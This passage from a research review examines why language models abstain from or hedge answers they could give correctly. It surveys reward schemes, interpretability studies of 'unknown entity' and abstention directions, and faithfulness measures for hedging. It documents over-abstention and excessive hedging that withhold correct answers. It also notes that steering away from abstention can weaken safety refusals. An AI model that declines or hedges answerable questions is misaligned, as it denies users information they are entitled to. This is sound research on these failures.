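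With the preliminary fine-tuning and γ = 0.2, the model got 52.9% right and declined 19.2%. When abstaining earned nothing, it got 55.2% right and declined 1.2%. The abstention reward therefore led to 2.3 fewer correct answers and about 15.7 fewer errors per hundred questions, so r was about 0.15, compared with a random baseline of 1.27.

The method's results still depend on its settings. Without the preliminary fine-tuning and with γ = 1, the model answered 32.2% of questions correctly and declined 36.0%. Its answers were less accurate than those of the model with no reward for abstaining (47.5% against 50.0%), so its extra abstentions were no better than random. Zhang and colleagues tested only one base model. They also warn that a reward based on past success could teach a model to decline more often on subjects it knows less well, such as minority cultures and topics in less common languages.

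#### Adjusting the advantage instead of the reward

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the ternary reward but change the advantage of abstentions after GRPO has calculated it. They add

w(1 − 2p̂),

where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct and w sets the strength, normally 1. If most attempts succeed, this makes abstaining less attractive. If most fail, it makes abstaining more attractive.

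They make the change at this point because adding the same term to the reward would alter the group's mean and standard deviation. On hard questions, that would reduce the advantage of the rare correct answers. When they added the term to the reward instead, average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%.

TIAR doesn't address the abstention trap. In the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, p̂ is 0, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 1.73 to 2.73. The method could therefore speed up a collapse into abstaining when a model gets few answers right early in training.

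TIAR's measured benefit is also small. On AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 test sets, TIAR had a higher abstention score than the plain ternary reward on 17, about what chance would produce. Average accuracy was almost unchanged, at 72.6% against 72.7%. Pan and colleagues ran each version only once, and the intermediate setting w = 0.3 did worse than both w = 0 and w = 0.5, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs by chance. Many of the test questions have no answer or are missing information, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a model withholds facts it knows.

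### Training a confidence report

Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to abstain. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, c, that the answer is correct. After training, a separate rule withholds the answer if c is below λ/(1 + λ).

The training reward has two parts:

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match outcomes. If the true chance of success is q, the expected reward changes with c at the rate 2(q − c). Training therefore pushes c up when it is too low and down when it is too high. No σ′(v) multiplies the whole expression, so the push towards an accurate report doesn't disappear because the model has stopped answering.

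The bonus for correctness, α, has to be greater than 1. Without the bonus, a model that had a 30% chance of being right and reported 30% confidence would earn 0.79 on average, while a model that was always wrong and reported 0% would earn 1. Training could then reward the model for getting worse at hard questions. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the first model would earn 1.39 on average and the second would still earn 1.

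On the same mix of questions that had led the gate to withhold answers, this training instead raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of its confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

Since the threshold applies only after training, one model could serve users with different error penalties without being retrained.

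A poor confidence estimate can still cause over-abstention. The smaller model continued to withhold about a fifth of its answers on questions it could get right more than 90% of the time. Che and colleagues attribute this to the simple linear probe they used to read confidence from the model's internal state. They haven't tested the method with confidence the model states in words. Their guarantee also assumes the grader uses a fixed rule. If a language model does the grading and gives credit for hedged answers, the reward no longer leads to exactly calibrated confidence.

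## The internal signals that decide between answering and declining

Che and colleagues' collapsed model could still answer known questions when forced to, so something other than its ability to recall answers must have made it decline. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal workings lead to its output, have found some of the signals involved.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous person's name. They call such a pattern a feature, or a direction when they treat it as a way to shift the whole list. A feature may accompany a behaviour without causing it, so researchers also strengthen or weaken the feature and check whether the output changes.

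### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name. It apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. But when they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball".

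To trace the difference, they built a replacement model that imitates parts of Haiku with 30 million more interpretable features. It suggests the following sequence:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups.
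4. The features that favour naming a sport can then determine the reply, "Basketball".

Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes declining as the model's default behaviour. The model answers only when a signal is strong enough to override that default.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features in Haiku itself. They also asked it to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, and one by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher.

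| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Hallucinates instead of declining |
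| A paper by Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" | Eventually declines instead of hallucinating |

Most of these results fit the account, but strengthening the "unknown name" features should have made the model decline the question about Jordan, and it didn't. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They add that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples can't show how often this circuit controls the model's replies.

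### Directions for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar signals in small open models. They collected nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for details such as a player's birthplace. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

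They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. For each feature, they calculated

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it.

A feature that is active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. To find general signals, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of entity and chose the top ones. The best features were in the middle layers.

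To steer the model, they added a multiple of the chosen direction to its activations:

x_new = x + αd,

where x is the original list of activations, d is the direction and α sets the strength. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The autoencoder came from the base model, before chat training, so fine-tuning probably reused a signal that the model had already developed.

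Declining those 100 questions was sensible, because the model didn't know the entities. There is less evidence for known entities. Steering made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player, and it made Llama 3.1 8B decline more questions about entities it knew. The effects were weaker in Llama and the larger Gemma model than in Gemma 2 2B, and adding the "known" direction to Llama didn't reduce its refusals.

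The added direction was also about twice as large as the activations it changed, so the model may have been operating well outside its normal range. When asked where Leo Barnhorst, a little-known player, was born, Gemma declined at strengths of 200 to 400, called him a professional soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600.

### Two ways for recognition to fail

Recognising a name is different from having the requested fact. A model may recognise the Suez Canal but not have learned how many ships used it in 1871. It may also have learned the opening date of a canal whose name it barely recognises. If recognition controls whether the model answers, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether it recognises the name and whether it has the fact.

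| | Strong recognition | Weak recognition |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact available** | Correct answer | Over-abstention |
| **Fact missing** | Hallucination | Justified abstention |

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by Karpathy, it hallucinated, naming a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer.

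Ferrando and colleagues' data suggest that such false recognition is fairly common. They tested their features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "known" feature was active for 6% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 13% in Llama 3.1 8B and 22% in Gemma 2 9B. (Some of the titles may have appeared in earlier text.)

Weakening recognition of Jordan produced uncertain replies, and steering made models decline questions about familiar entities, so a weak recognition signal can cause over-abstention. Neither study shows that it causes the over-abstention people see in practice, so that link is an inference. To establish it, researchers would need to find questions that a model declines on its own but answers correctly when forced, then show that its recognition signal is weak on those questions and that strengthening the signal restores the correct answers.

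The circuit also suggests how abstention training could make a model decline questions it can answer. Suppose a model answers whenever its recognition signal exceeds the default pressure to decline, and that the signals for the Suez, Panama and Kiel canals are 9, 6 and 3. With a default of 2, it answers questions about all three. If training raises the default to 5 without improving recognition, the model stops answering questions about the Kiel Canal, even if it knows the answers. It would therefore stop answering questions about obscure subjects first. Neither study measured these features before and after abstention training, so this remains a hypothesis.

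### Steering answerable questions into silence

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) measured the effect of steering on answerable questions more systematically in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the entity, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about the invented *Starlight Reverie*. They then subtracted the average activations for 64 real entities from those for 64 fictional ones and scaled the result to length 1 to get an abstention direction.

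Adding this direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made it decline more answerable questions. Subtracting it made the model decline fewer questions about fictional entities. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect, although the team ran that check only once. Directions calculated from unrelated sets of questions had weaker effects than those from matched pairs, probably because they reflected differences in topic and wording.

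This is good evidence that the direction can cause abstention on questions that have answers. It doesn't show how many correct answers the model lost, because the grader checked only whether the model declined. It also doesn't show that steering can fix over-abstention, because the model declined few answerable questions without steering.

#### Overlap with safety refusals

Steering against over-abstention could have side effects. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for *safety* refusals, Qwen invented an actress for a fictional film character it had previously said it couldn't recall. They warn that, conversely, reducing excessive abstention may weaken safety refusals.

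Estimates of the overlap between knowledge-based and safety-based refusals differ widely. Itai and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.19 between their most effective knowledge and safety directions, where 0 would mean unrelated. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of greatest overlap in six models. Son and colleagues matched the topic and format of the knowledge and safety prompts, which may have raised the similarity, while Itai and colleagues compared directions from different layers, which may have lowered it.

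Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a shared component. This adds little because the figure follows from the cosine similarity. Even two unrelated directions would score 0.71.

Three of the six models were trained further with CRaFT, Zhu and colleagues' abstention method, and then given safety training. Their similarities were slightly lower than those of the original models (0.75 against 0.79 for Llama), so this training didn't create the overlap. When safety training came first instead, the models lost much of their general ability and their accuracy on factual questions. Son and colleagues suggest that the safety objective can suppress responses broadly when abstention training follows it.

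*Dr. No* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, tests a version of steering that intervenes only if features associated with abstention are already active. This reduces the risk of pushing the model towards declining everything.

### Whether the withheld answer is still there

A probe is a simple classifier used to read information from a model's activations. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), a model instructed to withhold answers never gave one, but a probe identified the withheld answer every time from activations at the same token where the model went on to refuse. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) likewise found that chat training for safety doesn't erase the internal representations of refused information.

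These experiments show that a model can decline without losing the answer, but neither involved training a model to abstain when uncertain. Probes also need careful controls. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe's high accuracy isn't by itself evidence that the activations contain knowledge. If every unknown question in a test concerns a recent event, for example, a probe could succeed just by detecting recent dates. The study therefore compares each probe with predictions made from the question's text alone.

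Forcing an answer is a more direct test, because it shows whether the model can use the information. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems whose correct answers were all either true or false, with and without an "Unknown" option. With the option, the models abstained on 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. If all their other replies were definite answers, they lost about 1.35 correct answers for each error avoided, compared with about 3.8 if they had abstained at random.

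Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers treat as evidence that the models could solve these problems. But guessing alone would give 50%, so if a model either solved a problem or guessed, it solved about 32% of them. Many of the abstentions may therefore have reflected real uncertainty.

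Ling and colleagues also argue that the models reach the correct answer and that later layers override it. The models' written reasoning only weakly supports this. When the models abstained, a separate classifier found that their reasoning reached the correct conclusion in 40.6% of cases and a wrong one in 37.4%. The problems test logic rather than memory, so the results may not apply when a model withholds a fact it knows.

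The forced answers in Che and colleagues' experiment are better evidence about training because the questions were factual. The reward changed whether the model expressed its knowledge but left that knowledge largely intact.

### Facts that models recognise but rarely produce

A model may also contain information that forced answers don't reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every wrong one and calculate

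K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs.

Some researchers compare rankings of candidate answers based on a model's output probabilities with rankings from a probe that reads its activations. If the probe ranks the answers more accurately, they say that the model has hidden knowledge.

One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The example lists two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking answers by how likely Gemma 2 9B was to generate them put three pairs in the right order, so K was 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was true ordered five pairs correctly, and the probe ordered all eight correctly.

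Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers per question from each model. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best ranking based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

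The models weren't necessarily over-abstaining on those questions, because the probe only had to pick out the right answer from the possible ones it was given, whereas a user needs the model to produce it. A model that stopped declining such a question would probably give a wrong answer. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the answers the models had actually generated, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the list when it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%.

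The distinction matters for training methods that rely on internal signals. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds its abstention labels from the model's internal beliefs to reduce both over-abstention and hallucination. If such a signal shows only that the model would recognise the answer, training the model to reply could still lead it to hallucinate.

### Lost knowledge and blocked recall

Abstention training could reduce correct answers by changing what a model has stored, as fine-tuning did in Zhu and colleagues' rehearsal test. But general forgetting explains little of Llama's collapse on ARC-Challenge, because Gao and colleagues saw only a small loss after fine-tuning on ordinary answers. The "I don't know" labels might still have damaged the stored facts. Forcing the trained model to answer could help establish whether they did.

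Abstention may also interfere with recall by keeping a stored fact from reaching the point where the model produces its answer. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry facts about a named entity to the end of the question. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the "unknown" direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity.

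That effect was clear in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 9B, the strongest "unknown" direction reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, although the next strongest did so in nine. If recall is blocked this way, a model forced to answer may be wrong even though it still stores the fact, so testers who rely on forced answers could mistake a retrieval failure for lost knowledge.

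## How hedging obscures correct answers

Unlike an abstention, a hedged response may contain the correct answer, but the reader still has to decide whether to believe it. The hedging helps with that decision only if its wording differs between right and wrong answers, and in recent tests the difference was small.

### Four forms of hedging

Hedged replies to the same question can leave a reader in very different positions.

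| Form | Example | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge on a particular claim | "The Suez Canal opened in 1869, I think in November." | Rely on the year and check the month |
| General disclaimer | "The Suez Canal opened in 1869. I can make mistakes, so please verify important facts." | Check everything or nothing |
| Possibilities without a choice | "Sources give 1859, 1867 and 1869." | Rule out other years, but not pick one |
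| Refusal with a guess attached | "I can't say, but it may be 1869." | Treat the reply as a weak answer or as none |

A hedge can be most helpful when it applies to a particular claim, because it shows the reader which part to check. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of a reply that states plainly that Barack Obama is an American politician, then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." The paper scores the two claims separately, since only the second is in doubt.

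A model can also obscure a correct answer by expressing doubt about something the question didn't ask. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 2 13B, an open model, who directed the film *Anything Else*, using a prompt that called for expressions of uncertainty. The model correctly named Woody Allen but added that it was uncertain whether he had shared the credit, which makes the correct answer look less certain.

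If a model adds the same disclaimer to every reply, readers can't use it to judge any particular one. A list of possible answers narrows the options, but a reader with no reason to prefer one of three dates has only a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly, even if the model would have picked the correct date, 1869, nearly every time. A refusal that includes a guess is the hardest form of hedging to classify, and some graders count it as an abstention.

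Most research measures explicit phrases such as "I think" or "possibly". Yona and colleagues, for example, exclude implied doubt, as in "either x or y".

### When a hedge carries information

A hedge is informative if it is more common on wrong answers than on correct ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of being wrong, given a hedge = overall odds of being wrong × (share of wrong answers with a hedge / share of correct answers with a hedge).

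If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and the hedge changes nothing, however cautious it sounds.

*Wrong with Confidence* tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Each question appeared once in full and once with a key detail missing. The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers and didn't mention uncertainty, so any hedges were the models' own. The published rates, which include the 24.7% and 11.1% from the first section, imply roughly these counts:

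| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 | 200 |
| Not hedged | 579 | 390 | 969 |
| Total | 651 | 518 | 1,169 |

Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the others. Wrong answers were 2.2 times as likely as correct ones to be hedged, which raises the odds of being wrong from about 0.8 overall (518 wrong answers to 651 correct) to about 1.8 among hedged answers.

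A reader who discarded every hedged answer would avoid 128 errors but lose 72 correct answers, or 0.56 correct answers per error avoided. Discarding answers at random would lose 1.26 per error avoided, so the hedges carry some information. But 390 of the 518 errors had no hedge, and the error rate would fall only from 44% to 40%.

These hedges would rarely change what a sensible reader does. A hedged answer had a 36% chance of being right, and an unhedged one about 60%. The hedge therefore affects the decision only if the reader's error penalty λ is between 0.56 and about 1.5. Below that range, even hedged answers are worth accepting, and above it, even unhedged ones need checking.

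The study also reports an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.56. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more uncertain wording than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Only the wrong answer is hedged in about 22% of such pairs, only the correct answer is hedged in about 8%, and the remaining 70% tie. That gives 22 + 70/2, or about 57%. The published figure is slightly lower because the raters also had a separate category for assertive words such as "definitely".

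The missing details don't explain the weak result. On the complete questions alone, the models hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers and 8.2% of their correct ones, which gives nearly the same AUROC. The coding scheme may matter more, because the raters grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some mild hedges count as unhedged.

The value of a hedge also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose a model hedged at these rates but got 95% of its answers right. Out of 1,000 answers, it would hedge about 105 correct ones and 12 wrong ones. A reader who discarded all the hedged answers would lose more than eight correct answers for each error avoided. Hedging that is a useful warning in a weak model can therefore do more harm than good in a strong one, unless it becomes more selective as the model improves.

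### Matching the wording to the model's consistency

Hedging lets a model give correct answers that it would withhold if it abstained. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates this with a group of answers that each have a 60% chance of being correct. A model that must avoid errors has to decline the whole group, including the 60% that are correct. A model that hedges can give all of them and mark them as uncertain. Readers can then decide how much confidence they need, which suits them better than a single threshold chosen by the developer.

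Hedging tells readers which answers to doubt only if it varies from answer to answer. Yona and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can hedge every answer equally, in line with its overall error rate, without giving readers this information. They favour *faithful* hedging, in which the confidence of the wording matches how consistently the model gives that answer.

The measure comes from the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues. For each reply,

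faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

where the average runs over the claims in the reply. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only from the wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further replies to the same question that do not contradict it. In practice, another language model estimates both.

If a reader takes a plain "1869" as certain and "possibly 1869" as an even chance, the faithfulness of each reply depends on how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

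| Further replies that agree | "1869" | "Possibly 1869" |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The measure penalises unnecessary hedges as well as missing ones. To compare models, researchers sort the answers into ten bands by confidence, average the faithfulness scores within each band, and then average those results to get the conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) score. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5.

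The 2024 experiments tested five commercial models from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and almost never hedged, even when repeated attempts gave conflicting answers. An instruction to hedge uncertain answers raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA to 0.70, but adding worked examples to the instruction brought it back down to 0.53. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and failed to hedge answers that changed between attempts.

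The same instruction to hedge also increased abstention, from about 1% of questions under the ordinary prompt to 10%. The faithfulness scores exclude declined questions, so a model can avoid a low score by declining questions whose answers it would have worded badly.

#### A weakness in the score

Both Yona and colleagues (2024) and Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. This is correct for a model that states everything plainly, but other models with uninformative wording can score higher. If a model put "possibly" before every answer, its decisiveness would always be 0.5. If its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two would be 0.25, so the model would score about 0.75 even though readers couldn't use its hedges to decide which answers to doubt.

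A score of 0.6 or 0.7 may mean only that a model has begun to hedge more, not that it hedges the answers it is less confident in. To tell the difference, researchers need to check whether the model's wording changes with its confidence.

### Training and prompting for faithful hedges

Eikema and colleagues built their training method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, on the model's own replies:

1. Ask the model each question ten times.
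2. For each reply, calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Turn that share into a phrase, such as "possible" for 40% to 55%, "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and "certain" above 90%.
4. Have another model work the phrase into the reply, or add a set sentence such as "It is very likely" at the end.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the rewritten replies.

The method needs no answer key because the labels depend only on agreement among replies. Eikema and colleagues trained three open models on 5,654 PopQA questions and tested them on 932 others.

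| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | Trained, phrase worked in | Trained, phrase at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Most of these scores are no higher than the 0.75 that constant hedging would get, but the trained models didn't hedge constantly. OLMo 2 13B used the full range of phrases and scored 0.78. Using them in the same proportions but without regard to confidence would have scored about 0.63, so the result is good evidence that the model's wording followed its consistency. The improvement also carried over to Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77), neither of which appeared in training.

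Faithful wording can still be hard to use. On PopQA, where OLMo 2 13B got less than a quarter of its answers right, 34% of the trained model's replies described their answer as "impossible" and another 20% as "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director. A reader who wanted a name learns who probably did not direct the film, which is barely more useful than "I don't know". The doubt was usually justified, but the phrase table expresses low agreement as an outright denial.

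This affects the accuracy figures too, because the grader checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the reply. A reply containing the correct name would have counted as correct even if it called that name impossible. By this measure, the share of correct answers fell only slightly after training, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA, from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions and from 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA.

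The training also made some reliable answers sound too doubtful. The wording became less faithful on 94 of the 932 questions, and the drop was largest where the model was most consistent. "Very likely" appeared in 27% of replies to those 94 questions, compared with 7.5% of all replies.

The way the labels are made may explain part of this. A reply counts as "certain" only if all nine other replies agree with it, because eight out of nine is 89%, which is too low. If a model gives the same answer 95% of the time, all nine will agree in only about 63% of cases. In the other 37%, the training example labels the answer "very likely" or weaker when it should be "certain". More samples per question would reduce this error but take more compute.

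#### Prompting without training

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested how much instructions alone can change the way models express uncertainty. They ran 16 models on ten datasets covering factual questions, science, math and common sense. When the instructions didn't mention uncertainty, average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The models often sounded almost certain even when their answers varied widely.

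When Liu and colleagues simply asked models to express uncertainty, the averages rose only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best of several prompts chosen for each dataset. The hedges rarely matched the models' confidence. In 14 of the 16 models, how decisive the answers sounded did not correlate significantly across datasets with how consistent they were.

In MetaFaith, a strong model writes a system prompt that describes an assistant keenly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. This prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to 0.73. Across all datasets, the largest gain over an ordinary prompt was 0.30, and accuracy changed little.

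Much of the gain seems to come from hedging vocabulary. When Liu and colleagues removed the description of self-awareness and kept only the hedging examples, GPT-4o-mini still scored about 0.69. Since a model could score 0.75 by saying "possibly" every time, MetaFaith's scores are weaker evidence of selective hedging than those for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning.

The scores also depend on who judges the wording. Liu and colleagues added hedges to 300 PopQA answers and compared a language model's ratings of decisiveness with human ratings of the same phrases. The correlation was 0.67 with their own rating set-up and 0.21 with the one from the 2024 study. The 2024 study had reported general agreement with human ratings on 100 answers, but the low correlation is a reason to treat its exact scores with some caution.

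#### Consistent but wrong

A faithful hedge reflects how consistently the model gives an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. If a model says 1859 in all 20 of its replies, the faithful wording is a plain "1859", even if that date is wrong. Yona and colleagues (2026) call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. They think "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again.

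Someone told that an answer is "very likely" will usually think it is very likely to be true, and decisiveness is defined as the reader's estimate of the claim's truth. Hedging that faithfully reflects a model's consistency therefore misleads readers whenever the model is more consistent than it is accurate.

Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy don't solve the wording problem either. When Liu and colleagues combined each of two such methods with a request to express uncertainty, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score on PopQA dropped from 0.57 to 0.13 with one and to 0.21 with the other.

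Even a model that has the right probability can describe it badly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions from another system. For each prediction, the models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was.

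The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same prediction again. But they often ranked phrases inconsistently, for example by using a stronger phrase for a lower probability, and they were much worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood. Supplying the key statistics directly made them less sensitive to whether the topic was cancer or restaurants, but it didn't fix their wording. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is turning numbers into words. Their task involved another system's predictions, so it doesn't show how well models describe their own confidence.

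### Where hedges come from

Excessive hedging probably does not come mainly from ordinary training text. Yona and colleagues (2026) describe much internet text as authoritative in tone, and say that models trained only to predict it rarely express doubt. Developers who want a model to hedge therefore have to train it to do so, usually through supervised fine-tuning.

These labels can go out of date, as they can in abstention fine-tuning, and a model trained to hedge a fact it knows develops what Yona and colleagues call "hallucinated uncertainty". A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name, whether or not it knows the answer.

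Training on human preferences often reduces hedging instead. People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that sound sure, hedges become rarer. Yona and colleagues (2026) discuss this as a possible reason such models are so decisive, and cite several studies in which models became more overconfident after this training.

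Liu and colleagues tested Tülu 3 8B after each stage of its training. Their results are consistent with a tendency towards too little hedging but don't isolate preference training as the cause.

| Stage of Tülu 3 8B | No request for uncertainty | Best simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Preference training added | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 0.38 | 0.55 |

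Preference training barely changed the scores. The final model hedged slightly more faithfully when asked to and slightly less faithfully when not, though a change in the score doesn't show whether the number of hedges rose or fell. Tülu 3 was also often more reluctant to express uncertainty than Llama 3.1, even with prompting. Since Tülu 3 8B is built on Llama 3.1, the difference probably comes from the later training.

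In these experiments, models given an ordinary prompt mostly hedged too little, so turning a model into an assistant does not always make it hedge too much. Unneeded hedges became more common when researchers prompted or trained models to be cautious, as in the 2024 prompts and in Yang and colleagues' abstention training, where some correct answers included a refusal phrase.

#### Instructions to be cautious

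A company may tell its model to hedge for legal reasons. This instruction can make the model leave out information as well as make its claims sound weaker. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical detail, with and without an instruction to hedge. GPT-4o then compared each pair of replies and rated how thoroughly they covered the topic.

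With the instruction, the rating fell by 26.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 26.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge preferred the unrestricted reply in 95% of comparisons for Llama and 100% for Qwen.

Other style instructions also lowered the ratings. Asking for a professional tone lowered them by 13% for Llama and 20% for Qwen, and asking for plain language lowered them by 33% and 50%. Even banning commas had a large effect. Potraghloo and colleagues argue that these models rely on a narrow set of templates for thorough replies, which a new style rule disrupts. The requests were open-ended, so the results don't show how often a hedging instruction would remove a correct date or name.

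A developer who reads only the hedged replies may miss this kind of loss. In tests of rules such as the ban on commas, judging each Llama reply on its own showed an average drop in quality of 3.5%, while comparing both versions side by side showed a drop of 23.4%.

Asking a model to answer first and change the style afterwards may help. In tests by Potraghloo and colleagues, models that wrote freely and then revised their replies to avoid commas or the word "the" kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when they followed the rule from the start. The tests did not cover hedging, but the same approach would let a model decide on its answer before expressing any doubt.

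### How readers respond

A hedge helps a reader only if it changes what the reader does. According to Yona and colleagues (2024), the user study *"I'm not sure, but..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that expressing uncertainty in words can reduce people's over-reliance on a model when they are looking for information. Eikema and colleagues cite this study and work by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) to support the view that hedges help users judge how far to trust an answer.

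Hedging can lead people to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 200 of 1,169 answers. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would avoid 128 errors but lose 72 correct answers. If the same 200 hedges were spread at random, the reader would avoid about 89 errors and lose about 111 correct answers, yet an experiment that counted only errors would still make the hedging look successful.

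An experiment on hedging needs to report how much people rely on correct answers as well as incorrect ones. If it reports only reliance on incorrect answers, hedges that carry no information will seem to work, because they make people more cautious about every answer.

Most readers won't reject a hedged answer outright. Suppose that a hedge lowers the chance that someone accepts an answer from 90% to 60%. Across the 200 hedged answers, the reader would then accept about 38 fewer wrong answers and 22 fewer correct ones. The ratio is still 0.56, as it was for the reader who rejected them all. A stronger reaction makes both effects larger, but the exchange rate depends on which answers the model hedges. (Readers who know something about the subject could do better, since they would be more likely to keep the correct answers.)

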